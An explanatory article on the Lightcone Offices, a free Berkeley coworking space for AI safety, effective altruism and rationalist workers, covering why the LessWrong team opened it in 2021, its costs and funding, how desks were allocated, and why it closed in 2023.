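# How the Lightcone Offices in Berkeley were founded and run, 2021–2023

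## Why the LessWrong team opened an office

The Lightcone Offices were a free coworking space in downtown Berkeley, California, for people working on AI safety, effective altruism and rationality. The team behind LessWrong, an online forum, opened them in August 2021 and closed them on 24 March 2023. *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, 2023) described the users as people working on "x-risk/EA/rationalist things". Habryka led the team, and Pace worked with him on the office.

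X-risk is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. EA, or effective altruism, is a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Many are also longtermists, who believe that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Rationalists study how to reason better. Many of them belong to the community around LessWrong, and many worry about advanced AI. The concern these groups most often share is AI alignment, the part of AI safety research that aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

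Habryka usually calls all these people one "ecosystem". Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who had free use of the office, interviewed him for a podcast in early 2023. In the *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript* (2023), Habryka describes a single social network that goes by several names. Someone who works in one part of it tends to have friends, housemates or partners in the others, and to get money from the same few funders.

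The account of why the team wanted an office comes largely from Habryka. He wrote part of it in autumn 2021, weeks after the office opened, and gave the rest from January 2023 onwards, after he had decided to close it.

### Berkeley before the office

The network had a base in Berkeley long before 2021. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early home of alignment research, moved to an office beside the University of California campus, which it shared with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a group that teaches reasoning techniques. MIRI (2013) expected to meet the university's professors and students more easily, to use CFAR's rooms as extra space during week-long workshops, and to benefit from contact between the two groups. The staff kept irregular hours and asked visitors to get in touch first, so outsiders could not just drop in to work there.

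A local organiser made a more open attempt in March 2018 by starting the Berkeley REACH, a community centre with evening events, guest rooms and space to work. Habryka helped to secure the premises. Three months in, three to ten people usually worked there during the day, and the organiser, who had paid the first months' rent privately, was still looking for a grant.

People had long disagreed about whether to gather in the Bay Area at all. LessWrong's *The SF Bay Area*, a reference page on the forum, traces the argument back to 2016 or earlier. In 2017, CFAR found that moving to the region because of CFAR was one of the strongest predictors of an increase in a participant's "expected impact". This correlation may not be causal, since the most committed participants were presumably also the readiest to move. Critics complained that people arrived in Berkeley full of energy and then went quiet.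 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, left the Bay Area for the United Kingdom in 2019.

### From a website to a building

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, founded LessWrong after a series of essays, known as the Sequences, that he began on another blog around 2008. Habryka calls them the site's founding document. By 2016 and 2017, the site's activity and quality were falling. Habryka told Filan that much of the trouble was technical. LessWrong ran on an old copy of Reddit's code, which gave moderators no way to stop one hostile user from creating hundreds of fake accounts a day and downvoting everyone he disliked.

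Habryka had just left a job at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations. On a New Year's Eve walk, he asked Matthew Graves, who then had final authority over LessWrong, for permission to revive it. Graves had no plans of his own for the site and agreed. Habryka, who described himself as not much of a programmer, spent about a year building a new forum and inviting the old writers back.

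The writers wanted more than new software. When Habryka asked authors and commenters what kept them away, they usually said they expected the site to decline again. So he promised the core contributors that he would keep LessWrong healthy for five years. The team kept interviewing its core contributors about once a year, and those conversations eventually led the team to shift its focus away from the website.

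The team kept asking contributors what they wanted from LessWrong, and between about 2019 and 2021 they increasingly asked for help finding better collaborators, co-founders, or people to share an office with. Some wanted a place where they could engage with ideas in depth. Website features could not provide these things. Habryka reasoned that the website had always been a means to intellectual progress on alignment and rationality, so if the obstacles to that progress now lay outside the website, the team should work on them there.

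He did not tell Filan how many contributors answered this way, and the team had chosen interviewees whose work it valued. The interviews are therefore decent evidence of what established LessWrong writers felt they lacked, but much weaker evidence about newcomers or people who had drifted away from the community.

Habryka was also a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports longtermist projects, and that work had led him to see independent alignment research as a miserable job. He guessed that 60 to 70 per cent of the people doing it suffered from severe anxiety or depression, compared with about half of PhD students. Both figures were off the cuff, and his explanation is more persuasive than the numbers. He said that independent researchers feel responsible for an enormous problem, in a field without settled methods, with almost no mentoring, and that they usually work alone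 at home. Habryka expected such people to become depressed and stop within six months to a year, which having colleagues nearby might prevent.

Habryka thought LessWrong had tracked the danger from Covid well, but a forum could not rent a cluster of houses, run a testing schedule or produce vaccine for a few hundred people. He believed that a well-organised community could have done all of this in 2020. He estimated that if AI with general human-level abilities were twenty years away, five to ten of those years would be at least as crazy as 2020, and he wanted a group of people who could act together through them. This ambition went far beyond giving lonely researchers a desk, and it helps to explain why the team was soon talking about a campus. The lockdowns also created an opportunity, because many people had left the Bay Area and those who came back could choose again where to live and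 work.

In 2021 the team held a five-day retreat for people whose work it thought important to preventing human extinction. Habryka put the attendance at 60 to 70 in *The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure, come work with us!* (2021), his post announcing the team's new name, and later remembered about 80. At the end of the retreat, the team asked the guests whether they would join an in-person campus. Habryka recalled that 75 to 80 per cent said they would very seriously consider changing where and how they lived. He acknowledged that the answers may have been biased, because everyone had just spent a year and a half largely cut off from other people. The guests were also people the team already knew and trusted, and saying they would consider a move did not commit them to one.

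Habryka and his colleagues looked at several sites. They wrote a full prospectus for a campus in the Presidio, a federal park in San Francisco, and Habryka liked the idea of Treasure Island, halfway across the bay. But most of the people they wanted to work with were in the East Bay, so they settled on Berkeley. To try the idea out before building anything, they rented space from the coworking company WeWork and opened in August 2021.

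Habryka announced the new name within weeks, on 30 September 2021 according to the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's counterpart to LessWrong. By then "LessWrong" could mean the website, the organisation, or the team inside the organisation that ran the website, and Habryka had caught himself telling a meeting that LessWrong needed to work out what the LessWrong team should prioritise for LessWrong. He chose "Lightcone Infrastructure". In physics, a light cone is the region of space and time that a signal from a single point can reach, and he liked it as a symbol of how much of the universe a flourishing humanity might fill. He later joked to Filan that the team's first act under the new name was to bring the confusion back by creating the Lightcone Offices, though the office was already open when he announced the name.

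### What Lightcone hoped to achieve

*The LessWrong Team is now Lightcone Infrastructure* explains that Habryka founded the team because he believed a failing website was a key bottleneck for a community with great potential to affect the long-term future. Four years later, keeping the website in good order "no longer seems sufficient". The team had already built software that the investor Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute more than 30 million dollars in grants, and it had helped to run hundreds of local meetups. Habryka listed the office alongside these projects, as a space for organisations working to improve humanity's long-term future.

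Habryka also split the staff, putting Ruben Bloom in charge of the website and a new campus team in charge of physical space. He advertised for a generalist to join the campus team and help build "a thriving in-person rationality and longtermism community in the Bay Area".

The post invited anyone who wanted to build a campus of 1,000 people to get in touch. In the comments, a team member gave more considered figures, saying that success over the next five to ten years would include a hub of perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area and smaller hubs of 50 to 200 in other cities. This was a hope the team discussed among themselves, without a budget or timetable.

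That comment was a reply to a reader who thought Berkeley was the wrong place to invest. The reader had a friend who wanted to leave finance for AI safety but hesitated because every employer seemed to require a move to the Bay Area. The reader argued that organisations there were competing for the same few recruits, while New York, London and other cities were full of qualified people with nowhere to apply. The team member largely agreed, but pointed to a chicken-and-egg problem. An office needs tenants, and the Bay Area already had several rationalist and longtermist organisations that could fill one. This is a good reason to start in Berkeley, but it does little to address the worry that each new amenity there would make other cities even less attractive.

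In reply to another reader at the time, Habryka said he thought a community would need to do very good research, act effectively in fast-moving crises, and negotiate when the stakes were high and large resources were involved if the arrival of advanced AI was to go well. He thought a campus would help because people communicate far more fully face to face.

He put the underlying theory more bluntly in January 2023, in the message announcing the closure. He wrote that the office's value had depended substantially on the existing EA, alignment and rationality ecosystem being "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". If it was, then "pouring gas into this existing engine" and fixing its faults was one of the most valuable things anyone could do. By then he had lost confidence in this premise, and hindsight may have made the theory tidier than it was in 2021. But it fits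 the tone of the 2021 post, in which he credited rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists with having "achieved an enormous amount".

Under this theory, an office does no alignment research itself but changes how much other people get done. Its value is roughly the value of their work times the extra amount of it that the office makes possible. A better office therefore increases whatever good or harm the work does on balance.

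For the office to be worthwhile, several things therefore had to be true. The members' work had to be good for the world on the whole. A lack of company and shared space had to be holding them back, and an office had to relieve it. The benefit also had to reach the right people. In 2023 Habryka described Lightcone's projects as growing the things around them "pretty indiscriminately". If that was accurate, the office's value depended on the average effect of everyone who got a desk, not just the best researchers. Finally, the members had to be people who would not have found a comparable place without Lightcone. This was most plausible for independent researchers working at home, but Habryka's 2021 post described an office for organisations, some of which could presumably have rented rooms themselves.

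The evidence Habryka had gathered by August 2021 was almost entirely about the need for company. The interviews, his experience as a grantmaker and the interest shown at the retreat all suggested that people wanted to work near one another. Habryka and Pace later explained that the team had started in a WeWork because it was "prototyping whether people even wanted an office". Such a trial could measure demand, but neither it nor the earlier evidence could show whether people's work was making the world safer. The team started the project on the assumption that the ecosystem was on track, and a full office could not confirm or refute that.

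## The premises, the services and what they cost

WeWork rents out furnished, serviced offices on short terms, which let the team open within three weeks. An ordinary lease would have taken longer to arrange and committed Lightcone to one building for one to two years. The office was near the university campus and a station on BART, the regional rail network. Local organisers described it in 2022 but left out the address for privacy.

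The team then stayed much longer than a trial required. Habryka and Pace explain in a footnote to *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that they spent about a year working out where to move permanently, and that during this time they often wanted to be free to leave within two months.

### The search for a permanent site

On 10 March 2022, Habryka and Pace visited a building a block from the downtown BART station. They had found it in an online listing for a coworking space called Coworking With Wisdom, but it turned out to be mainly a Buddhist centre, Dharma College. It had about 35,000 square feet, and the executive director, Wangmo Dixey, was open to renting them most of it while she kept teaching daily meditation classes upstairs. At Pace's request, she unlocked a temple room full of golden statues, with a ceiling some 40 feet high.

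Pace admired the place and thought many members would have enjoyed a lunchtime meditation session. But he strongly preferred to own a whole property, and as far as he remembers they never spoke to Dixey again. They also looked at two religious colleges in Berkeley, but neither worked out.

The team came closest to moving in 2022, when it nearly signed for an ordinary office. At the last minute it learned that the lift needed replacing and would be out of use for the first two months, when the team would need to move heavy furniture up about three floors. The other side refused to negotiate, and the team withdrew. Later that year Lightcone bought the Rose Garden Inn, a run-down Berkeley hotel, and planned to move the office there, but kept it in the WeWork until the office closed.

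### Rooms, meals and houses

Teams and individuals had rooms inside the WeWork. In early 2023 Lightcone paid WeWork between $1,000 and $6,000 a month for each room, depending on the number of desks. Lightcone rented two floors, about 14,000 square feet in all, for most of the summer of 2022, when several programmes were bringing visitors to Berkeley. One was SERI MATS (now MATS), a training programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors.

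Habryka's rough furniture inventory included 40 standing desks, 40 office chairs and 20 sofas. Lightcone provided full meals, well-stocked kitchens and nap rooms. Pace later complained that he couldn't have a fully dark nap room in the last office building he had used, because fire rules required visible lighting. Members carried keycards and could bring guests. Staff made announcements and asked for feedback on the office Slack, which had some channels for particular members and others for everyone.

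Visitors from out of town could book stays of up to three weeks in the Lighthouses, which were houses that Lightcone leased. Pace compared them to Airbnbs rather than group houses. Guests were often visiting the office or attending a conference or retreat nearby. When Pace announced the office's closure in January 2023, the first of the two Lighthouses had already shut, and the second was to stay open for a few more months, until its lease ended.

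Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who publishes on LessWrong, made a case for this kind of support after reviewing grant applications in late 2021. He thought people doing important work lose a surprising amount of time and energy to errands, meals and small worries about money. In his view, a good office with free food and interesting people nearby could remove many of these at modest cost, if whoever ran it chose sensibly whom to help. He warned that he was not objective, since he had friends at Lightcone and was roughly the kind of person the office would benefit. His argument makes the benefit plausible, but he offered no measurements of its size.

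### The people who ran it

In January 2023 the campus team was Habryka, Pace, Jacob Lagerros and Rafe Kennedy, and the office took up only part of their time. Habryka guessed that the office used about $75,000 of core staff time a year, plus about $5,000 a month for contractors. In a budget he published in June 2023, he counted half a staff member's salary and one contractor for the office and the Lighthouses together.

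These figures probably understate the burden of running the office. Pace believed he had to spend at least a fifth of each week in a space, and ideally about half, to notice what problems people were having and how the culture was changing. He also counted stress and lost focus among the drawbacks, which a budget doesn't include.

Lagerros's *How my team at Lightcone sometimes gets stuff done* (2022) describes staff who worked full time and in person, kept one day a week for outside meetings, and were expected to answer direct messages almost immediately. In the comments, a colleague wrote that the campus team did much of its concentrated work in pairs, while the website team tolerated fewer interruptions. Colleagues disagreed about how chaotic Lightcone was. One said that priorities changed suddenly and that staff sometimes took on too much and dropped things, but another thought the organisation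 had plenty of structure.

The team was also willing to pay for speed. In *How I buy things when Lightcone wants them fast* (2022), Lagerros described asking suppliers how much of a delivery time was for clearing earlier orders, making the item and shipping it. He then looked for a part he could shorten, perhaps by paying for overtime or collecting the goods himself. He once got a batch of sofas in two days by offering to rent a truck and fetch them. Lagerros did not connect any of his examples to the office, and some custom beds he bought were for a retreat venue. But the office's rent reflects the same preference for speed over price.

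### What the office cost

Habryka gave monthly figures for rent, food and drink, and contractors, and a yearly figure for staff time. The last column below shows the monthly cost divided by 40, which is local organisers' estimate of how many people worked there in a typical week in mid-2022.

| Item | Per month | Per year | Per weekly user, per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rent | $70,000 | $840,000 | $1,750 |
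| Food and drink | $35,000 | $420,000 | $875 |
| Contractors | $5,000 | $60,000 | $125 |
| Core staff time | $6,250 | $75,000 | $156 |
| Total | $116,250 | $1,395,000 | $2,906 |

Lightcone was spending about $2,900 a month on each weekly user's workplace, while a single room within walking distance of downtown Berkeley rented for about $1,600 to $1,800 a month that summer. The average is rough. Someone who came in once counts as a weekly user, so a full-time desk cost more than $2,900. But the average also leaves out guests, who ate the food and used the rooms. Habryka thought that counting them would raise the number of visitors by 30 to 50 per cent, which would lower the cost per person to between $1,900 and $2,200.

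The offices cost about $116,000 a month, including staff time. Some readers of the closure announcement calculated $185,000 a month, or $2.22 million a year, because they counted the yearly $75,000 for staff time as a monthly cost.

One reader multiplied the correct monthly figure by eighteen months and got about $2.1 million, but Habryka replied that the true total was probably closer to $3 million. Lightcone had rented the second floor for five or six months, which raised the rent to about $140,000 a month and increased the food bill. Habryka also estimated that the furniture had cost $136,000, though he expected to reuse about half of it. His total is plausible, since nineteen months at the usual rate, plus five and a half months of extra rent and a doubled food bill, come to about $2.8 million before furniture.

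In its budget from June 2023, Lightcone put a year's spending on the office and the Lighthouses at $2.25 million. This is close to the readers' mistaken $2.22 million only by coincidence, because it also covers the houses and a year in which Lightcone had rented the second floor. If the budget year was roughly 2022, the office would account for $1.7 million to $2 million of the total, leaving $200,000 to $500,000 for the Lighthouses, furniture and anything else. Lightcone's total spending in the same budget was $10.5 million, including $6.25 million for renovating the hotel.

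### The price of flexibility

Habryka and Pace admitted that the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be. If so, a cheaper office would have cost about $47,000 a month, and Lightcone was paying an extra $280,000 a year for a quick start and the freedom to leave. The extra expense was reasonable in the first few months, when nobody knew whether people would come. It looks worse in hindsight, because the team stayed about nineteen months, long enough to serve out a one-year lease.

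The premium may have been larger than they thought. Habryka later wrote that the two floors had cost about $1.2 million a year. A reader who had looked for offices in Berkeley in early 2023 replied that ordinary leases were listed at $3.25 to $3.75 per square foot per month. At those prices, 14,000 square feet would have cost between $550,000 and $630,000 a year, about half what Lightcone paid. WeWork's price included utilities and services that an ordinary tenant pays for separately, so the real gap was smaller. Habryka agreed that a longer commitment would have been cheaper, and expected an ordinary lease to cost much less even with services added.

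He put the rent for the two floors at $1.2 million a year, which is $100,000 a month, but he had earlier put it at $140,000 a month. At the higher figure, Lightcone was paying nearly three times the listed price per square foot.

### Who paid for it

Lightcone was not a separate legal entity, and it received grants through CFAR, its fiscal sponsor. In the first half of 2021, just before the office opened, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) listed $1,055,000 from Jaan Tallinn for LessWrong. For the second half of the year, the fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) listed $380,000 from Tallinn and $500,000 from the Casey and Family Foundation for Lightcone.

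Habryka was one of six people who recommended grants in that second round. Mowshowitz was another, but he could not recommend money for Lightcone because of his ties to the team. In the fund's process, each recommender states how valuable additional money would be to each applicant, and the donors then decide how much to trust each recommender.

The largest grants on record came from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of effective altruist causes. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support* describes two grants, together worth $4.5 million over two years, and gives the offices and the LessWrong forum as examples of Lightcone's work. Open Philanthropy made the grants in September 2022, about six months before the offices closed.

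Habryka said that the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had also given Lightcone a lot of money in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and Lightcone may have had to return some of the money. In June 2023 Habryka thought there were good arguments that Lightcone owed FTX's creditors about $1.5 million, and that they might ask for as much as $4 million.

The grants from Tallinn, the Casey foundation and Open Philanthropy were all for general support, so it is impossible to work out how much of the office each funder paid for.

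### Whether the money was well spent

One reader argued that the same money would have supported far more research in Europe. He assumed that the office had the equivalent of 30 full-time workers, who would have been only about a third less productive without it, partly because many could have paid for a shared office themselves. By that estimate, the office added ten person-months of work each month. He estimated that $185,000 a month could instead pay for salaries, housing and office space for 50 people in Europe who would not otherwise be doing such work. He offered to start with five people for $20,000 a month and reach 50 by the end of the year.

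The reader was using the inflated monthly cost. At his rate of $3,700 per person, the correct figure of about $116,000 would have supported 31 people, who would still have done three times the extra work he credited to the office. By his reckoning, the office was the better use of the money only if an extra month of work from its members was worth about three times as much as a month of work from the new recruits.

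Pace essentially replied that it might well be. In his experience, people given free money nominally try to please the donor, and usually produce nothing, noise, or work that follows existing incentives. Finding 50 people to accept funding would be easy, but getting them to do specific, difficult things would be much harder. He pointed to the SERI MATS scholars, only a few of whom had written great LessWrong posts. He thought free offices were worthwhile only where teams were already working on good projects, because those teams would use the resources well even if the provider exercised little judgement.

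This is a sensible warning about recruiting 50 people in a year, but Pace did not dispute the estimate that members became only a third more productive, and neither man had data on it. Pace's defence also assumed that the office's surroundings were healthy, which Habryka had come to doubt.

They also disagreed about whether money was scarce. The reader thought that a severe lack of funding was holding back work on AI risk. Pace said he was used to a world with two multibillion-dollar funders who could not find enough to spend their money on, so the office had probably not taken money from another project. That may have been true for most of the office's life, but the argument was weaker by the time he made it in 2023, because one of the two funders was presumably FTX, which had collapsed by then.

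Pace did not think cost had played much part in the decision to close, and he expected Open Philanthropy would have kept paying. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes a further $2.96 million over two years, of which $2.59 million was for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. The other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for the rest of Lightcone's work. Lightcone had already decided to close the office by then, so the grant is not evidence of whether Open Philanthropy would have kept funding it.

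Charging for desks would have given some evidence of how much its users valued the office. When Pace announced the closure, he offered to put members in touch with WeWork so they could rent their rooms themselves. Habryka has since come to favour charging whenever possible, even if it means losing some worthwhile arrangements, because he finds that people behave less strangely and flatter their hosts less when they pay.

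## Who was admitted and how

Lightcone offered desks for free, so it had to choose among the people who wanted one. Pace did much of this work, and recalled in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* (2023) that he spent "a fair amount of time and effort on gatekeeping" while managing the office.

### From application to desk

People could apply for a short visit or for regular access. A guide by local organisers for effective altruists visiting Berkeley in summer 2022 mentioned the application but left out the link, so newcomers presumably had to get it from someone they knew.

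Pace usually began by reading some of the applicant's public writing. He then asked a couple of the applicant's references whom he trusted what they knew about the person. He found that many of them were surprisingly good at giving honest answers. He sent his decision by email, at least in the one case he has described in detail.

This method suited applicants who had published and knew somebody Pace trusted. It gave him much less information about capable people who had no publications and knew nobody he trusted. Pace gave no figures for how many people applied or were turned away, so it is impossible to say how selective the office was.

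Successful applicants received either standing access, which roughly 140 people had in mid-2022, or an agreed visit. Members' guests did not need to apply, but this route was little help to people without contacts. In their guide, the organisers told readers to ask their host about the rules and recommended meals at the coworking spaces as a good way to meet people.

Many SERI MATS participants used the office for two and a half months. Pace came to think this was too much to invest in people he hardly knew. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, he wrote that he would rather have held something like a four-day workshop, thought through problems with them, and picked a smaller number for further support.

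One participant's experience counts against a stricter filter. In a comment on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, this person wrote that they learned more than three times as fast with so many alignment researchers to talk to as they had working where there were none. This is one grateful visitor's subjective estimate, but a four-day workshop might well have screened out some of the people who had the most to gain from being around other researchers.

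### Pace's criteria

In January 2023 Pace told members that he had mostly admitted people whose work on existential risk the Lightcone team respected or was excited about, and people and organisations in good standing in the EA and longtermist world, along with their staff and affiliates. Signs of good standing included widely read research, major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX, and a record of founding organisations that had got a lot done.

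He kept out people he expected many others to find very unpleasant to work near, for example because they lacked basic social skills or scared people. He also kept out anyone the team thought had violated important norms, such as by lying or committing sexual assault.

Good standing had "really dominated" many of Pace's choices over the previous twelve months, a period covering nearly all of 2022, but he no longer trusted it as a guide. It seemed to him that more and more of the people who qualified were not there because they cared about ethics, and he knew of no great work they had done. One person he interviewed at the office often could not tell whether newcomers were interested in a piece of research or trying to work out how to get rewarded, because both kinds asked similar questions. If people who met the newcomers could not tell, Pace was unlikely to do better from some public writing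 and a couple of references.

Relying on good standing also gave funders some indirect influence over who got a desk. A large grant from Open Philanthropy or FTX counted in an applicant's favour, whatever Pace thought of the work. Both also funded Lightcone, and so helped pay for the office.

One reader of the closure announcement, *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, had assumed that Lightcone would filter out effective altruists whose views it thought were bad. Pace replied in the comments that the office was meant to support the EA community, and "we do not get to unilaterally decide who is part of the community". He asked himself more what a good custodian of that community would do with the resources than what he or Lightcone wanted. People who had put in the work to be members in good standing therefore got in even if he had little respect for them. He did use some discretion, and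 avoided parts of the movement that he thought were behaving horrendously.

Because he thought as a custodian, he also regularly tried to welcome people from places with few connections to the rest of the community, such as the first effective altruist from a particular country, organisation or line of work. He did this even when he was not excited about the person or the field, because he thought the whole community would benefit if its parts knew one another better. This must have offset some of the advantage that well-connected applicants had, though he did not say how many people were admitted this way.

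A custodian's approach is reasonable for a shared resource that a community's funders pay for. But a custodian largely accepts the community's judgement of who deserves support, and so repeats any mistakes in it.

### A contested visit

The application that Pace has described most fully came from Nonlinear, a small EA organisation that helped start new projects. In early 2023, two of the people who ran it asked to visit for a week. Pace did not know them well. The references he contacted from their list were positive or strongly positive, but someone else strongly advised against inviting them and passed on complaints from people who did not want to come forward.

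Pace found these reports vague and hard to picture. Part of him thought they justified a refusal, but he did not want a system in which vague anonymous descriptions of very bad behaviour could get someone banned, because anyone could easily abuse it. He also wanted to form his own impression, and a week was a small commitment. He accepted the visitors and told one of them in the decision email that the concerns weighed on his mind.

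During the visit, in March, someone at the office privately objected to the visitors' presence. Pace drafted a warning for the office Slack that would have let them stay, but did not post it after the objector advised against it. He insisted on talking to one of the visitors because he was considering withdrawing the invitation and wanted to let her give her side.

The objector agreed that nobody should be condemned on hearsay, but argued that a community acting only on public, well-documented complaints will fail to deal with many genuine ones. Pace's rule does have this drawback, but it also prevents a single hostile referee from keeping someone out by repeating claims that nobody can check. A long investigation by Pace and a public dispute followed, and Nonlinear contests the allegations.

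Pace could refuse applicants with poor social skills if he expected many people to find them unpleasant, even when nobody had accused them of doing anything wrong.

### How selection looked to applicants

According to the 2022 visitors' guide, most people who applied for regular access were unlikely to get it, because space was limited and the offices were selective. The criteria were unclear, so applicants might never learn why they had been refused. The guide's best advice was that Lightcone would probably reject anyone not working on longtermist projects that excited its team. But according to Pace, good standing mattered more than the team's enthusiasm in many of that year's decisions. Even organisers who knew the local community well may not have realised this.

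Constellation, the other main office for longtermists in downtown Berkeley, was thought to be usually harder to get into than Lightcone. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation with a team of about 30, ran Constellation mainly for the staff of established organisations. Its users included people from Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund, MIRI and Lightcone itself. In July 2022 it had no application form. Lightcone's members included alignment researchers, people building the longtermist community and some rationalists. Lightcone was the more realistic option for someone working alone or on a small project.

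Access to Berkeley's coworking spaces later became easier to understand. By 2025 Constellation had a website and a programme for visiting fellows, and another AI safety space, FAR Labs, had an online application form for visitors and members.

In October 2022, before FTX collapsed, Habryka wrote that the arrival of Lightcone and Constellation, together with much more money and status, had made the "inner circle dynamics" among Bay Area longtermists a lot worse. Although he considered himself well informed about the community, he worried about being left out of something important. He also feared that founding the office had done harm by "enshrining some kind of social hierarchy" that had little to do with what he cared about.

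Habryka also acknowledged that he had felt strong social pressure to exclude people who were interesting but slightly awkward. He had given in, and thought this was "probably a terrible mistake". Pace's criterion was meant to exclude people whom many others would find very repellent, a much higher bar than slight awkwardness. If Habryka's memory is right, the office was turning away people whom its stated rule would have let in. He did not say how many people this affected or where the pressure came from.

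Habryka made these remarks in a long list of things that were making him gloomy. He suspected that he was gloomy partly because his surroundings had become more professional and had lost much of what he liked about them, and he knew that people in this position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the past. But his admission about awkward people is harder to discount, because it concerns his own decisions.

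When a reader asked why some researchers seemed to think more clearly away from Berkeley, Habryka mainly blamed a "strong, high-stakes but still quite ambiguous status-hierarchy" in the Bay Area. People felt they had to hold certain views and show "good judgement" to get by there. The office's admissions probably contributed to this. A desk was a valuable sign of approval, and someone who did not get one could not tell whether the problem was their work, their manner or their lack of contacts.

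Free access could also complicate relationships among people who were admitted. At the start of the *Filan Cabinet Podcast with Oliver Habryka Transcript*, Filan disclosed that he had received money from a fund where Habryka made grants, and that Habryka provided him with free use of the office. He evidently thought the free access might affect how people judged the interview.

### Advice for the next office

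John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who had worked at the office since shortly after it opened, offered the most detailed alternative. He had given his views to someone who was thinking of setting up another research space, and he posted a lightly edited version under the closure announcement.

Wentworth recommended choosing people who want to understand agents (systems that pursue goals) over people who mainly want to reduce the risk from AI. In his experience, people who approached alignment with curiosity and a wish to explore shared this interest. He also recommended choosing people who were working hard to improve themselves or to help others improve, and named the alignment researchers Alex Turner and Nate Soares as good examples. He thought at least 60 to 70 per cent of the people in an office should score highly on each trait, because a clear majority sets the mood and the default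 topics of conversation.

He accepted that another organiser might want a different atmosphere and so need to select for different traits. But he thought those traits should be distinct from competence and status, so that the office would turn down some competent or high-status people. Otherwise, competition for status would probably get much worse. Good standing in the EA world fails this test almost by definition, since it is a form of status. Respect for an applicant's work could pass if the team was willing to refuse famous people whose work it did not respect.

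One reader strongly disagreed with selecting for an interest in agents, saying it would be bad to lock in particular approaches to AI safety research. Another thought the advice was fine for a single, perhaps smaller office that was one hub among several. This seems right, since such an office can specialise without narrowing the field. But in 2022 Berkeley had only two main offices for longtermists, and the other was harder to enter, so a strict preference for one approach at Lightcone would have left many alignment researchers without a comparable place to work.

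Wentworth also wanted very few people whose main work was strategy, forecasting or building up the field. These subjects are easier to join in on than technical research, so it takes fewer such people to turn most conversations towards them. He thought people at Lightcone had talked about these subjects far too much, and that this was one of the main things that had gone wrong there.

A reader who otherwise liked the idea of a specialised office defended the strategists. The reader thought 10 to 20 per cent might be a suitable share of strategists in an office built around one research agenda, but argued that somebody had to work out how the technical research was supposed to reduce the risk. Otherwise, researchers could miss better approaches or fail to notice that their work was useless. The reader also thought the field had too little strategy work overall and would have welcomed some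 offices where 70 per cent of people did it. Both this reader and Wentworth could be right if strategists had their own office, because Wentworth was describing how conversation changes in a shared room and the reader was concerned with the needs of the whole field.

His last suggestion was to charge for desks, even if grants covered most of the cost. He argued that when something valuable is free, people will always line up for it, and the provider has to keep turning them away. Status then decides who gets in, and he said the unpleasant dynamics this creates had "burned out the lightcone team pretty hard". He would have let members pay to bring extra guests, perhaps after a free allowance, so that staff had to refuse fewer people and fewer people felt terrible about being refused.

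Lightcone later moved in this direction by charging for most things at Lighthaven, the event campus it built at the Rose Garden Inn. But a fee at the Lightcone Offices would have reduced the gatekeeping without ending it. A desk cost far more than many independent researchers could have paid themselves, and if Lightcone had heavily subsidised the price, it would probably still have had more applicants than desks. Many of those who could afford the fee would have paid it with grant money, so the funders' opinion of them would still have mattered.

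## How the office was used and why it closed

Many of the people Pace admitted seldom came in. In summer 2022 about 140 people had standing access, but according to the local organisers' guide for visitors, about 40 worked there in a given week. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka published a graph from Lightcone's keycard records of how many different people used a keycard in each week of 2022 except the first three. Because the graph counts people, it doesn't measure how much work they did there.

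It also leaves out guests. If the organisers' figure of 40 covered only people with keycards, adding Habryka's allowance of 30 to 50 per cent for guests gives 52 to 60 people in a typical week.

Habryka estimated that 500 to 600 people used the office while it was open. This total included 200 to 300 guests, partygoers and visitors from outside the period of the graph, so he must have started from about 300 keycard users. That is more than twice the number of people with standing access in mid-2022, which suggests that many came for a visit or a summer and then left. The larger total also includes anyone who came to a single party. The weekly figure of 40 is the most useful for judging how much work the office supported, although the organisers did not explain how they arrived at it.

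Lightcone had rented the WeWork to find out whether people wanted an office, and the numbers showed that they did, at least when it was free. But in a typical week about 100 of the 140 people with access did not come in. Some were presumably out of town, but others must have had another place to work, and for them the office was only a convenience.

### Who worked there

By January 2023, three organisations had their main office at Lightcone: FAR (now FAR AI), which does technical research on AI safety; AI Impacts, which studies how AI might develop and what might follow; and Encultured, a start-up founded by people worried about existential risk. The organisers had listed AI Impacts as a user of Constellation in July 2022, so it probably moved later that year or had staff in both places.

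SERI MATS participants made up much of the summer crowd, and the rest were mostly independent researchers and small teams. Some SERI MATS mentorships were still running at the office when Pace announced its closure.

Pace named a few cases of people putting real effort into one another. Alex Mennen gave a series of maths talks. Wentworth ran sessions he called Framing Practica, after exercises he had posted on LessWrong in which people look for new examples of a general idea, such as equilibrium. Several people worked together on shard theory, which holds that a learning system's values grow out of many small drives, each reinforced in particular situations. Pace thought some of them were hoping to do "something incredible".

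He considered these exceptions. He wrote that most people did not have great aspirations for themselves or for each other, and he was not sure why. Part of the trouble was that an office leaves out much of people's lives, such as socialising. He judges whether people are committed to something by whether they make art about it, such as songs, stories and in-jokes. Soon after the office opened, he sensed that nobody would make art about it. He also thought few new projects had come out of collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together.

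Pace's test about songs reflects his hopes more than it measures the office, since plenty of good laboratories have no songs. His remark about collaborations is a more serious criticism. LessWrong's contributors had asked the team for help finding collaborators and co-founders, and by his account the office mostly failed to provide them. But he gave no count of new projects, and nineteen months is a short time for strangers to meet, come to trust each other and start something. Although Pace was looking for a different benefit, it also helps if two old friends get more done because they share a room.

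### What people said they gained

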